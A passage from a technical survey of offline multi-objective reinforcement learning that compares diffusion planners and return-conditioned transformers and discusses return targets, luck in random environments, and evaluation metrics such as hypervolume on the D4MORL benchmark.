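The models described so far predict one action at a time. *MODULI* (Yuan, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) instead trains a diffusion model to generate a short plan, a sequence of future states. The model takes as input both the weight vector and a vector return averaged over the steps of the trajectory.

For each training example, the program adds random noise to a segment of logged states and gives the network the noisy states with the trajectory's weights and returns. The network is trained to predict the noise by reducing the squared error. The program occasionally blanks out the weights and returns so that the same network also learns to predict noise without them.

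At runtime the planner removes the noise in ten steps, and at each step the program combines two predictions from the network:

1.5 × (noise predicted with the condition) − 0.5 × (noise predicted without it)

This subtraction pushes the plan further toward the request than the conditional prediction alone would. It is less clear whether it also strengthens the effect of the weights, because Yuan and colleagues include the weights in the second prediction in one formula but omit them in their pseudocode. If both predictions include the weights, the subtraction mainly amplifies the return request.

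The plan contains states but no actions, so a second network, an inverse dynamics model, infers the action that leads from the current state to the next one in the plan. The robot takes that action, observes the result and plans again. Only the next state in the plan affects the action directly, so its prediction error counts ten times as much in the loss. Plans cover 32 states for the hopper and the walker and 4 for the other robots.

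MODULI sets its target return to the highest value on a scale adjusted to the weights, and uses an additional network to adjust the plan for unseen weights. Later sections cover both. The basic planner has the same ambiguity as MORvS(P), because its weights are also D4MORL's labels and its returns carry mostly the same information.

### One planner per component

TORA, the method of Li and colleagues that learns from comparisons, uses the weights only to combine its planners, one for each component. At every denoising step, it adds up their noise predictions, each multiplied by the user's weight:

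ε(x) = w₁ε₁(x) + … + wₙεₙ(x)

Here x is the noisy plan and εᵢ is the prediction from the planner for component i. A weight of zero switches a component off, and adding a component requires training one more planner without changing the others. An inverse dynamics model turns the plan into actions, as in MODULI.

Adding predictions may look like a rough heuristic, but it follows from a standard result. Let p_ref be the distribution of trajectories that the planner learns from the whole log, before any fine-tuning. For each component, Li and colleagues look for the distribution p that maximizes

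(expected Rᵢ under p) − β × KL(p ‖ p_ref)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far p departs from p_ref, and β sets the price of departing. The best distribution is

pᵢ(τ) = p_ref(τ) × exp(Rᵢ(τ)/β) / Zᵢ

where τ is a trajectory and Zᵢ is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Trajectories with high returns become more likely, but only if the log makes them possible. The same formula with the weighted return in place of Rᵢ gives the distribution that the user wants:

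p_w(τ) = p_ref(τ) × exp((w₁R₁(τ) + … + wₙRₙ(τ))/β) / Z_w

Now raise each pᵢ to the power wᵢ and multiply the results. The exponentials combine into the exponential of the weighted return. The copies of p_ref combine into p_ref raised to the power w₁ + … + wₙ, which is simply p_ref because the weights sum to one. Apart from a constant, the product is therefore p_w. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and taking the gradient removes the constants:

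∇ log p_w(τ) = w₁ ∇ log p₁(τ) + … + wₙ ∇ log pₙ(τ)

The gradient of a log-probability is called the score, and the noise that a diffusion model predicts is proportional to the score of the noisy data. This justifies adding the predictions.

The derivation requires every planner to start from the same reference, use the same β, and favour trajectories in proportion to exp(Rᵢ/β). TORA's training doesn't guarantee the last condition. Because the comparisons discard the size of each difference, one planner may favour its component much more strongly than another. A one-unit gain in each recorded reward would then not count equally, even with equal weights.

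#### Noisy plans

The identity holds for clean trajectories, but the planners work almost entirely with noisy ones. Du, Durkan and colleagues (2023) showed in *Reduce, Reuse, Recycle* that this difference matters when diffusion models are combined. Multiplying two distributions and then adding noise gives a different result from adding noise to each and then multiplying. The sampler needs the score of the noised product, but adding the models' scores gives the score of the product of the noised distributions.

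For TORA, the difference has a fairly simple form. A noisy plan x could have come from many clean plans. Write E for the average over those clean plans under p_ref. The weighted objective should multiply the reference probability of x by

E[exp((w₁R₁ + … + wₙRₙ)/β)]

but adding the predictions multiplies it by

E[exp(R₁/β)]^w₁ × … × E[exp(Rₙ/β)]^wₙ

again leaving out constants. By Hölder's inequality, the second expression is never smaller than the first. The two are equal when x could have come from only one clean plan, as at the very end of denoising. They differ when the possible clean plans trade the components off in different ways.

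Suppose β is 1, the weights are equal, and there are two noisy plans. Plan X is equally likely to have come from a fast trajectory with returns (2.2, 0) or an economical one with returns (0, 2.2). Plan Y must have come from a balanced trajectory with returns (1.4, 1.4).

| Noisy plan | Correct factor | Factor from adding the predictions |
|---|---|---|
| X (fast or economical) | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| Y (balanced) | 4.1 | 4.1 |

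The balanced trajectory has the highest weighted return, so the sampler should favour Y, but the summed predictions favour X. Once the sampler has moved towards X, the remaining steps can only produce the fast trajectory or the economical one, even though the user asked for a compromise between speed and economy.

Du and colleagues found failures of this kind in simple two-dimensional examples and blame the sampler rather than the trained models. They use a Markov chain Monte Carlo method to take several random correction steps at each noise level before moving to the next. A sampler that follows the summed scores slowly enough reaches the right distribution once the noise is gone. *MCMC-Correction of Score-Based Diffusion Models for Model Composition* (2023) adds a step that accepts or rejects each correction, and it works with ordinary diffusion models without retraining. TORA's published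 sampling rule does not include such corrections.

In practice the error may be small. In *Diffusion Blend*, Cheng, Doudi and colleagues (2025) address the same problem for image generators, where a user might weigh beauty against faithfulness to the prompt. They derive the exact correction to the reference model, which contains the logarithm of an average of exponentials, and then replace that logarithm with the plain average of the reward divided by β. This average is linear in the reward, so the corrections for several rewards can be added. They present this as an approximation, and their blended models often came close to models fine-tuned for one particular weighting.

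The approximation is most accurate when β is large compared with the differences in return. With β at 10 instead of 1, both factors for X in the example are 1.12, the factor for Y is 1.15, and the sampler favours the right plan. But a large β keeps the planner close to the average behaviour in the log, so the user has less to choose from.

#### Random dynamics

Random environments cause a different problem, because the formula for p_w raises the probability of whole trajectories, including events that the robot doesn't control. Suppose a safe action always earns 2, and a gamble earns 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing. The log contains both actions equally often, and β is 1. The formula then gives 99.6% of the probability to trajectories in which the gamble succeeds. The planner produces such a trajectory, and the inverse dynamics model outputs the gamble action. The gamble still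 succeeds only one time in ten, so the average reward is 1, half of what the safe action earns.

The algebra behind the addition rule still holds here because it doesn't use the dynamics, but no policy can produce the resulting distribution. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their optimum may not factor into a policy and the environment's transition probabilities, and they list highly random environments among TORA's limitations.

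Restricting the search to distributions that a policy can produce generally breaks the addition rule. The log-probability of a trajectory then gains a term for each random event, which measures how much better or worse the new state is than expected. These terms depend on the best policy for the chosen weights, so they are not weighted sums of the terms for the separate components. If the dynamics are deterministic and the starting state is fixed, the terms are zero and the rule is again exact for clean trajectories. The D4MORL robots are random only in their starting states, so good results there can't show how well TORA works when the dynamics are random.

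A value function avoids this mistake because it averages over luck. *Flow Matching for Offline Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Actions* (Khan, Nahim and colleagues, 2026) uses one to bring in the weights. Its policy network takes the state and the weight vector but no return target, and generates an action through a series of random jumps between the available actions. A second network estimates a separate future return for each component, and the weighted sum of these estimates is Q_w(s, a). Training favours actions in proportion to exp(β Q_w), where a larger β now means a stronger push towards high returns. In the gambling example, the gamble has a value of 1 and the safe action has a value of 2. With β at 1 and perfect estimates, the ideal policy chooses the safe action 73% of the time.

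Khan and colleagues draw the weights at random throughout training instead of taking them from labels in the log. The network first learns to imitate the logged actions whatever the weights, and the value estimates make the weights matter only in the last phase. The weights therefore keep their meaning as rates of exchange between the recorded rewards, unlike D4MORL's return-share labels. However, the method gives up the main simplification of offline sequence models and depends on value estimates that may be wrong for actions the log rarely contains.

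## Choosing the return target that goes with a weight vector

MODT(P), MORvS(P) and MODULI require a return target as well as a weight vector. During training, the two match because both come from the same trajectory. At runtime, the user has to choose the target, and nothing ensures that it fits the weights. *Hybrid Sequence Modeling and Reinforced Verification for Controllable Target-Conditioned Decision Making* (2025) uses one symbol for the return recorded in the data and another for the return requested at runtime, but both reach the network through the same input.

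### Requests that no trajectory fulfils

With a single reward, a common choice is to ask for the highest return in the data. Doing the same for each component separately causes trouble. Take the three outcomes A, B and C from the first section, with the labels that D4MORL's return-share method would give them:

| Outcome | Speed | Energy saving | Weight label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | (0.2, 0.8) |
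| B | 3 | 3 | (0.5, 0.5) |
| C | 4 | 1 | (0.8, 0.2) |

The highest speed return and the highest energy return are both 4, so the target becomes (4, 4), which no trajectory earned. Suppose the user combines it with the weights (0.8, 0.2). The weights and the speed target both match C, but an energy return of 4 occurs only in A, under the opposite weights. The training data has no example of this combination, so the network has to extrapolate, and its action may resemble C's, A's or neither. Zhu and colleagues also argue against maximum targets because they don't appear in the training data and because competing components can't all reach their maximum together.

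The conflict gets worse as the run goes on. If the car drives as in C, the program subtracts 4 and 1 from the target, and near the end the model receives a return-to-go of about (0, 3), which sets a target of three units of energy saving for the last few moments.

An achievable target can also contradict the weights, as (1, 4) does with (0.8, 0.2). Some achievable targets are missing from the log. In *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022) tested return-conditioned models on a task where a point moves on a plane, gaining 1 in a goal region and losing 1 in a ring around it. Their log came from a random walk that usually spent longer in the ring than in the goal, so positive returns were very rare, and the models never learned to earn one.

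### Predicting the target from the weights

Zhu and colleagues begin by putting the components on a common scale:

scaled Rᵢ = (Rᵢ − minᵢ) / (maxᵢ − minᵢ)

The minimum and maximum are the lowest and highest values of component i in the dataset. This min-max scaling stops a component with returns in the thousands from dominating one with returns in the tens, but it does not make a target achievable. The outcomes A, B and C become (0, 1), (0.67, 0.67) and (1, 0), and the target (4, 4) becomes (1, 1), which is still unachievable.

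To find a suitable target, they fit a linear regression from the weights to the returns, G = f(w). When a user raises the weight on running, the regression raises the running target and lowers the jumping target. Fitted to A, B and C, with w as the weight on speed, it gives

speed target = 0.17 + 5w

energy target = 5.17 − 5w

At equal weights the target is (2.67, 2.67), a little less than B earns. At w = 0.8 it is (4.17, 1.17), a little more than C earns, and at w = 1 it asks for a speed return of 5.17, higher than any in the log. As w changes, these targets trace a straight line, while the front bulges outwards, so the line asks for too little in the middle and too much at the ends. The errors are still much smaller than with (4, 4). (The example uses unweighted returns. Zhu and colleagues plot their fit for returns already multiplied by the weight, where the errors have a different shape.)

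The evaluation on MO-Hopper uses 501 weight vectors, with running weights spaced evenly from 0 to 1. The labels cover running weights only from 0.32 to 0.56, so about three quarters of the targets are extrapolations. Zhu and colleagues suggest that other regression or clustering methods could also work, but leave them to future research.

### Expert targets for amateur data

Zhu and colleagues fit the regression only on expert data, even for models trained on amateur data, because a regression through poor trajectories predicts returns below the best available. They say that fitting only the best trajectories for each weight vector gives a similar result in practice, but report no figures.

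The amateur models thus receive information at runtime that the amateur log may not contain. This matters when interpreting the paper's finding that models trained on amateur data sometimes beat the policies that produced it. On MO-Ant, MORvS(P) reached a hypervolume of 6.07 million, compared with 5.61 million for the amateur behaviour policies. On MO-Swimmer, it reached 27,900, compared with 21,100.

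Expert targets may account for some of this lead, but probably not all of it. On MO-Swimmer, an imitation model that received the weights but no return target did slightly better still, at 28,200. Training with squared error averages the logged actions, which removes much of the random disturbance in the amateur data. MODULI, which takes its targets from the amateur data, beat the behaviour policies on all six tasks, but it is a different model, so we can't infer from its results how MORvS(P) would do with amateur targets. Refitting the regression on the amateur data and rerunning the same models would test this directly. Until then, it is safer for a practitioner who has only mediocre logged data to treat Zhu and colleagues' amateur scores as somewhat optimistic.

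### Measuring returns against what the weights allow

Yuan and colleagues instead rescale the returns before training, so that a value of 1 means roughly the best return in the data for that trajectory's weights. At runtime the target is always 1 for every component, and the user sets only the weights. This removes the contradiction, but the user can no longer ask for a particular amount of speed.

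They compare two ways of doing this against a baseline, global normalization, which applies the min-max formula to the whole dataset and then sets the target to (1, 1). In the car example, this target corresponds to a return of (4, 4), which is impossible.

Predicted normalization trains a small network R̂(w) to predict returns from weights, using only the undominated trajectories. Training minimizes the squared error ‖R̂(w) − g‖², where g is a trajectory's vector return, averaged over its steps as MODULI requires. The program then divides each component by its prediction:

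scaled gᵢ = gᵢ / R̂ᵢ(w)

If the network predicts (4, 1) for the weights (0.8, 0.2), outcome C becomes (1, 1). A worse trajectory with the same weights but returns of (3, 0.5) becomes (0.75, 0.5).

Neighbourhood normalization needs no network. For each trajectory τ, the program collects the trajectories with nearly the same weights,

B(τ) = {τ′ : ‖w(τ′) − w(τ)‖ ≤ ε}

and applies min-max scaling within that group:

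scaled gᵢ = (gᵢ − min of gᵢ in B(τ)) / (max of gᵢ in B(τ) − min of gᵢ in B(τ))

Yuan and colleagues set ε to 0.001 for two components and 0.003 for three. On MO-Ant, with 50,000 labels spread evenly over their range, a typical group has about 150 trajectories.

Suppose a group contains the returns (2.0, 2.1), (3.0, 2.9) and (2.9, 3.0). After scaling, they become (0, 0), (1, 0.89) and (0.9, 1). The request (1, 1) then corresponds to (3.0, 3.0). No trajectory earned that return, but two came close. This works as long as the better trajectories in a group are better on both components. If the trajectories differed only in their trade-off, the scaled returns would spread out between (0, 1) and (1, 0), and the original problem would recur on a smaller scale. In Yuan and colleagues' plots for the amateur walker, the good trajectories cluster near (1, 1).

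They measured the hypervolume of the same planner under all three schemes:

| Data (unit of hypervolume) | Neighbourhood | Predicted | Global |
|---|---|---|---|
| MO-Walker2d, expert (10⁶) | 5.20 | 5.18 | 2.70 |
| MO-Hopper, expert (10⁷) | 2.07 | 2.07 | 1.48 |
| MO-Walker2d, amateur (10⁶) | 5.03 | 4.94 | 4.02 |
| MO-Hopper, amateur (10⁷) | 1.98 | 1.94 | 1.58 |

On the expert walker data, hypervolume was 5.20 million with neighbourhood normalization and 2.70 million with global normalization. Requesting (1, 1) probably caused the lower result, rather than min-max scaling itself, because MORvS(P) also uses min-max scaling but takes its targets from the regression, and it reached 5.14 million on the same data.

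Global normalization hurt performance less on the amateur walker data, possibly because amateur returns vary more for any given weights, which gives the planner more examples of how better runs differ from worse ones. Global normalization also had the lowest sparsity of the three there, which Yuan and colleagues attribute to different weights producing similar behaviour. Predicted normalization falls slightly behind on amateur data because undominated trajectories are scarce. The network underestimates some of the best returns, so a few trajectories score above 1, and setting the target to 1 then requests a lower return than the best in the data.

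### How closely achieved returns follow the target

Zhu and colleagues tested MORvS(P) with a range of targets on the five two-component tasks, using expert data. They plotted the achieved weighted return against the requested one, after normalizing both. Inside the range of the data, achieved returns stayed close to requested ones. They write that the models also generalize to targets outside that range, but in the plot's caption they claim only that the models follow targets between the recorded minimum and maximum. They give no figures for the error in either case.

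A weighted return also hides errors in the trade-off. With equal weights, A and C both have a weighted return of 2.5. A model that received a request for C and produced A would score perfectly on this test.

In *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues (2025) measured one component separately. They used the constrained decision transformer, which Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*. This model has no weight input, but takes one target for the reward and another for a safety cost, which should stay below a limit. Users typically ask for the highest reward in the data and a cost equal to the limit, so the pair may well be infeasible.

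Wachi and colleagues set the cost target to 20 on nine simulated robot tasks. The average cost ranged from about 0.2 for a walking robot to about 45 for a four-legged robot running in a circle. It exceeded 20 on two tasks and stayed far below 20 on several others. These robots and rewards differ from D4MORL's, but the results show how much a single component can differ from its target.

To fix this, they find a good target by experiment. They run the trained model with a few pairs of targets and fit a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the achieved returns and the uncertainty of each prediction. At each step they consider only targets whose cost is very likely to stay within the limit, first to learn which targets are safe and then to find the one with the highest reward. With tuned targets, the model met the limit on all nine tasks. On the circle task, the cost fell from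 about 45 to 15, while the normalized reward fell only from 0.47 to 0.41. For a one-legged hopper, whose cost had been far below the limit, the reward rose from 0.68 to 0.83.

The tuning requires trials in the real environment and a starting target known to be safe. Wachi and colleagues accept that a few runs may be unsafe even so. A weight-conditioned model would probably need more trials, because the best target changes with the weights. *Target Return Optimizer for Multi-Game Decision Transformer* (2025) avoids such trials by working out a target for each game from the offline data. But each game has only one score, so the method does not have to handle conflicts between reward components.

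### Training on impossible requests

*Q-learning Penalized Transformer for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead trains the model to handle a bad target, using a technique inspired by Liu and colleagues. Suppose the target is a reward of 90 at a cost of 20, but the best logged trajectory within that cost earned only 60, at a cost of 15. The program copies this trajectory, adds 30 to the reward-to-go and 5 to the cost-to-go at every step, and adds the copy to the training data. The model learns to respond to the impossible target with the best safe behaviour in the log.

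The technique needs a rule for which target to relax when the targets conflict. Hu and colleagues give the cost limit priority over the reward. A weight vector could supply the rule instead. For the weights (0.8, 0.2) and the target (4, 4), the program would copy C, the trajectory with the highest weighted return. Such copies would also teach the model to treat weights as exchange rates rather than as shares of the return. Hu and colleagues do not try this because their model has no weight input.

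### Luck in random environments

A return-conditioned model can copy actions that earned a high return only by luck. *You Can't Count on Luck* and Brandfonbrener and colleagues analysed this problem in 2022, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) still lists it as a fundamental limitation of decision transformers.

In the gamble from the previous section, a risky action earns 10 one time in ten and a safe action always earns 2. A model given a target return of 10 always takes the risky action, because nothing else in the log earned that much. The user can fix this by setting the target to 2.

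A lower target doesn't always help. In an example from *You Can't Count on Luck*, a safe action always earns 1. One gamble earns 1 half the time but loses so much otherwise that it averages −2.5, and a second gamble never earns exactly 1. The log contains all three actions equally often. With a target of 1, the model still takes the first gamble a third of the time and averages −0.17. More data would not change this, because a third of the trajectories that earned 1 came from that gamble.

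Brandfonbrener and colleagues constructed a case with two actions in which no target makes the model reliably choose the better one. The good action succeeds 90% of the time but appears in only 10% of logged runs, while the bad action succeeds 10% of the time and appears in the other 90%. Success earns 1 and failure earns 0. Successful runs with the good action make up 0.1 × 0.9 = 9% of the log, and successful runs with the bad action make up 0.9 × 0.1 = 9%. With a target of 1, the model therefore picks each action half the time and succeeds in 50% of runs, although always picking the good action would succeed in 90%. With a target of 0, it almost always picks the bad action. Testing different targets would reveal the low success rate but couldn't raise it above 50%.

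#### Luck with several components

With a vector return, chance can also decide which component does well. Suppose a car can take one of two routes, and the log contains both equally often:

- the steady route always earns (5, 1) for speed and energy saving;
- the uncertain route earns (6, 0) or (0, 6), with equal probability.

A user who cares only about speed should take the steady route, which earns 5 for speed, while the uncertain one averages 3. But if the target is (6, 0), the highest speed return in the log, the model always takes the uncertain route. The weights may not correct this mistake. If the program estimates them from each trajectory's returns, as Lin and colleagues do, it labels the lucky runs (1, 0) and the steady ones (0.83, 0.17), so the user's weights of (1, 0) also favor the uncertain route.

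Methods that look for the best recorded returns can also be misled by lucky outcomes. Suppose a cautious action always earns (3, 3), and a gamble earns (4, 4) a quarter of the time and otherwise (1, 1). Each of these returns is split equally between the two components, so neighbourhood normalization puts them all in the same group. The scaled target (1, 1) then corresponds to a return of (4, 4), so the model gambles and averages only 1.75 on each component. Predicted normalization has the same weakness, because (4, 4) is the only undominated outcome. Liu and colleagues similarly warn that lucky starting conditions can distort their measure of a dataset's difficulty.

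#### When the target is reliable

Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove a limit on how far the average return can fall below the target, given unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model. Let each reward lie between 0 and 1, and let a trajectory have H steps. The target must occur with probability at least α in the log from every starting state. At each step, the reward or next state may depart from its predictable value with probability at most ε. The program must also subtract each reward from the target, as the decision transformer's loop does. The shortfall is then at most

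ε × (1/α + 2) × H²

With α = 0.1, ε = 0.0001 and 10 steps, the bound on the shortfall is 0.12 out of a possible return of 10. With 500 steps, it is 300 out of 500, which guarantees very little. This is the worst case, and the shortfall should be smaller on most tasks. If the environment is fully predictable after the starting state, ε is zero and so is the shortfall.

Wachi and colleagues prove a related result for pairs of targets, with an extra error that shrinks as the dataset grows. The data must cover the pair itself, which gets harder with more components. If each of three components has ten possible levels, there are a thousand combinations to cover.

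#### Averaging out the luck

*You Can't Count on Luck* proposes ESPER, which sorts trajectories into clusters and replaces each recorded return with the average for its cluster. One network assigns the clusters, and a second predicts the next state from the cluster and the history so far. Training penalizes the first network if its clusters improve the second one's predictions, so a cluster should describe how the agent behaved and not how lucky it was. ESPER then trains an ordinary return-conditioned model with these averages as the returns.

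In the three-action gamble, ESPER scored the full 1.0, while the decision transformer scored −0.02 even with its best target. In a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, where the agent wins by making a 128 tile, ESPER's best win rate was 81%, compared with 57% for the decision transformer. ESPER needs a reasonably accurate model of the environment, and its adversarial training can be sensitive to its settings.

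The same averaging should work for vector returns, although the published tests use only one reward. The uncertain route would be labeled (3, 3) and the steady route (5, 1), so a request for (5, 1) would lead to the steady route. D4MORL's weight labels are already partly protected against luck, because Zhu and colleagues match them to each policy's expected returns. Its return targets still come from single runs, but the benchmark hardly tests the effect of luck.

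Hu and colleagues instead use learned value functions to choose actions at runtime. One estimates each action's future cost and rules out actions likely to exceed the limit, and another picks the remaining action with the highest expected reward. Like the value functions in the previous section, these average over random outcomes, but the method's theoretical analysis still assumes nearly deterministic dynamics.

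## How closely behaviour follows the weights, seen and unseen in training

Testing whether a model follows its weights means comparing the trade-off each weight vector specifies with the trade-off the robot makes. Most published results instead report how good the best outcomes are when the model runs on a range of weights, which is easier to measure. By that measure, the leading models nearly match the policies that produced their training data.

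### Scores on D4MORL

Zhu and colleagues test each two-component model on 501 weight vectors, with the first weight rising from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.002. They use 325 vectors for the three-component hopper. They run the model five times per vector from slightly different starting states, take the median return, and compute the hypervolume of the undominated outcomes. The published score is the average over three training runs.

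The table gives hypervolume on the expert data. CQL(P), the value-based method in Zhu and colleagues' comparison, is conservative Q-learning with the weights as an extra input. The MODULI scores come from Yuan and colleagues, and the TORA scores come from Li and colleagues, who tested TORA on four of the tasks.

| Task (unit) | Behaviour policies | CQL(P) | MORvS(P) | MODULI | TORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
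| MO-Ant (10⁶) | 6.32 | 5.76 | 6.41 | 6.39 | 6.21 |
| MO-HalfCheetah (10⁶) | 5.79 | 5.63 | 5.78 | 5.79 | 5.71 |
| MO-Hopper (10⁷) | 2.09 | 0.33 | 2.02 | 2.09 | – |
| MO-Hopper-3obj (10¹⁰) | 3.73 | 0.78 | 3.42 | 3.57 | – |
| MO-Swimmer (10⁴) | 3.25 | 3.22 | 3.24 | 3.24 | 3.17 |
| MO-Walker2d (10⁶) | 5.21 | 3.21 | 5.14 | 5.20 | 5.16 |

On the expert data for the five two-component tasks, MORvS(P) and MODULI score within about 3% of the behaviour policies, which leaves little room for a better method to improve on them. Both score slightly higher than the experts on MO-Ant, though luck may explain some of that, since dropping the dominated outcomes tends to keep the lucky runs. The models differ more clearly on the amateur data, where MODULI beats MORvS(P) by 14% on MO-Hopper, 15% on MO-Swimmer and 20% on the three-component hopper. The two are within 2% of each other on the other tasks.

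TORA, which trains without weights, trails MODULI by 1% to 3%. When Li and colleagues plotted the two sets of outcomes together, the fronts largely overlapped.

Differences this small are hard to interpret because the same model gets different scores in different papers. For MORvS(P) on the MO-Ant expert data, Zhu and colleagues report 6.41, Yuan and colleagues 6.36, and Lin and colleagues 6.08. This spread of about 5% is larger than TORA's deficit, though part of it may be because Lin and colleagues used only 101 weight vectors and averaged the runs. Baselines vary even more. On the MO-Hopper expert data, conservative Q-learning scored 0.33 in Zhu and colleagues' version and 1.71 in Lin and colleagues' version, so the low numbers for CQL(P) are weak evidence against value-based methods in general.

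### What hypervolume leaves out

Hypervolume can be high even when a model's behaviour doesn't depend on the requested weights. Zhu and colleagues trained an imitation model on MO-HalfCheetah, using amateur data with the narrowest spread of weights. The model received neither weights nor a return target, yet its hypervolume was 4.05 million. That is 71% of the 5.68 million that the amateur behaviour policies reach over the widest spread, because one decent compromise between speed and energy saving dominates most of the space.

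A model can also respond to the weights in the wrong direction. Take the outcomes A (1, 4), B (3, 3) and C (4, 1) from the first section, and suppose a model produces C when the user puts most of the weight on energy saving and A when the user puts most of it on speed. The outcomes are still A, B and C, so the hypervolume is still 11.

The calculation also discards dominated outcomes. If 498 of the 501 weight vectors made the car crawl and earn (1, 1), and the remaining three produced A, B and C, the score would again be 11. Sparsity would not reveal the problem either, because it is calculated from the same three outcomes. Zhu and colleagues plot dominated outcomes and found noticeably more on MO-Hopper and MO-Walker2d than elsewhere. But they colour an outcome as dominated only if its weights are within the range they consider achievable, and they allow a tolerance of 3% to 8%.

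### Testing each weight vector

The simplest remedy is to average the weighted return over all the weight vectors tested. This average, called expected utility, includes every outcome. For the weights (0.2, 0.8), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.8, 0.2), a model that assigns A, B and C correctly averages 3.27, while the model that swaps A and C averages 2.07.

Zhu and colleagues decided against this metric, on the grounds that they assume only a linear reward function and cannot collect feedback from users. The objection is puzzling, since a linear function of the returns is all the calculation needs. Lin and colleagues computed it with their 101 weight vectors, and the ranking changed:

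| Data | Hypervolume, MORvS(P) | Hypervolume, Lin and colleagues' diffusion policy | Average weighted return, MORvS(P) | Average weighted return, diffusion policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MO-Hopper, expert | 1.97 | 1.67 | 1,640 | 2,580 |
| MO-Hopper, amateur | 1.68 | 1.88 | 1,400 | 4,060 |
| MO-Walker2d, expert | 5.05 | 4.98 | 1,610 | 1,860 |
| MO-Walker2d, amateur | 4.93 | 4.97 | 1,710 | 2,010 |

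On the MO-Hopper expert data, MORvS(P) has an 18% higher hypervolume but earns 36% less for the average user. Lin and colleagues explain that most outcomes of Zhu and colleagues' models for weights outside the training data fall far below the front, where they don't add to the hypervolume.

This comparison is somewhat harsh on MORvS(P). About three quarters of the weights tested on MO-Hopper lie outside the range of the labels, and a user who stayed inside it would probably do better. Lin and colleagues' method also used 30 trial runs per weight vector for tuning. A model that learns return shares from its labels will lose some weighted return even if it matches them perfectly. Still, the evaluations in both papers cover the full range of weights from 0 to 1, and hypervolume does not show how poorly many of them turn out.

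An average can hide failures too, so it would help to publish the loss at each weight vector:

loss(w) = highest w · R among all known outcomes − w · R achieved by the model

The swapped model loses 1.8 at each of the unequal weightings, (0.2, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.2), but nothing at (0.5, 0.5), so a user has reason not to trust it at those two unequal weightings.

#### Checking the order

A weaker test needs no reference outcomes at all: when the weight on speed goes up, speed should not go down. This follows from the definition of the weighted return. Let R be the best outcome for weights w, and R′ the best for weights w′. Then

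w · R ≥ w · R′ and w′ · R′ ≥ w′ · R

and adding the two inequalities gives

(w′ − w) · (R′ − R) ≥ 0

Suppose w′ moves 0.1 of the weight from energy saving to speed. The inequality then requires the signed change in speed return to be at least as large as the signed change in energy return. If neither outcome dominates the other, speed cannot fall and energy saving cannot rise. The test works for either meaning of the weights, because a model trained on return shares should also pass it, since a larger speed share on the front also means more speed.

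*MoMo* (Syed, Parimi and Williams, 2026) imposes a similar requirement on a robot planner with a single safety setting between 0 and 1. For the same start and goal, a lower setting must produce a less risky plan. Few papers on several reward components report this check, although it requires only sorting results they already have.

#### An alignment score

*Foundation Pareto Flow Policy for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, from November 2026, does score individual weight vectors. For each one, it takes a reference outcome y from the front and the model's outcome ŷ, and computes

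½ × (1 + cosine of the angle between y − w and ŷ − w)

The result lies between 0 and 1, and higher is better. In most of the tests, MODULI and the paper's own model, FP2, score above 0.9. MO-Hopper is the exception when part of the weight range is missing from the training data:

| Model | Hypervolume (10⁷) | Alignment score |
|---|---|---|
| MODULI | 2.07 | 0.43 |
| FP2 after its first training stage | 2.01 | 0.92 |
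| FP2 after its second training stage | 2.08 | 0.56 |

The model with the lowest hypervolume has by far the best alignment. FP2's second stage trains only on the best trajectories and is meant to improve alignment, but here it raised hypervolume and sharply lowered the alignment score.

However, the formula oddly subtracts weights from returns. This would hardly matter with raw returns in the thousands, but then no pair of positive outcomes could score below 0.5. MODULI scores 0.43 on MO-Hopper, so the paper must have rescaled the returns. If returns are scaled from 0 to 1, with weights of (0.5, 0.5) and a reference outcome of (0.8, 0.8), an outcome of (0.55, 0.55) gets a perfect score of 1 and an outcome of (0.45, 0.45) gets 0. The score jumps at an arbitrary point and does not measure how far the model fell short. MODULI's low score is still a good reason to look at its individual outcomes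 on MO-Hopper.

### Weights missing from the training data

Real logs rarely cover all trade-offs, so several experiments remove some weights from the training data. Zhu and colleagues compared their three spreads of weights on the amateur data for MO-HalfCheetah. In millions, the hypervolumes were:

| Spread of training weights | Behaviour policies | MODT(P) | MODT without weights | MORvS(P) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
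| Wide | 5.68 | 5.69 | 5.54 | 5.77 |
| Medium | 5.69 | 5.68 | 5.61 | 5.77 |
| Narrow | 4.21 | 4.86 | 4.72 | 4.80 |

Hypervolume does not fall with the medium spread, which still covers nearly every weight. It falls by about 15% with the narrow spread, where all weights lie between about one third and two thirds. Both models still beat the behaviour policies in the narrow-spread data, but the weight input contributes little to the gain, since MODT without weights also beats those policies easily.

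Yuan and colleagues built two harder versions of every D4MORL dataset. Both remove 30% of the trajectories after sorting them by their first weight. The Shattered version leaves three evenly spaced gaps in the middle, so the model has to interpolate. The Narrow version cuts 15% from each end, so it has to extrapolate.

These gaps are small. The original labels on MO-Hopper cover running weights only from 0.32 to 0.56 and are spread evenly, so a Shattered gap is about 0.024 wide, and no weight in it is more than about 0.012 from a training example. The Narrow version removes about 0.036 at each end. On MO-Swimmer, which has the widest range of labels, a Shattered gap is about 0.08 wide and the Narrow version removes about 0.12 at each end. A good result therefore shows that a model can handle small gaps in its data, but it is little evidence of how the model would do with a log in which nobody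 ever tried to save energy.

To score the missing regions, Yuan and colleagues introduce return deviation. They train a network R̂ on the complete expert data to predict the best vector return for each weight vector, then compare the model's outcome with that prediction:

return deviation = average of ‖R(w) − R̂(w)‖² over the missing weights

A lower value is better. This measure compares the outcome for each weight vector with a target for that same vector, so it would detect a model that swaps A and C. Because the targets come from D4MORL's labels, the measure tests whether the model produces the right return shares. A model that maximized the weighted return instead would score worse.

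The scale of the published deviations is unclear. On the Narrow amateur data for MO-Hopper, an imitation model with a weight input has a deviation of 5,220. If that is an average squared distance, its square root is about 72, which is small compared with the several thousand that good policies earn on each component. Yet Yuan and colleagues describe the same model's returns there as extremely low, so the numbers may be unsquared distances. Comparisons between models on the same task should still be meaningful.

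### The sliding adapter

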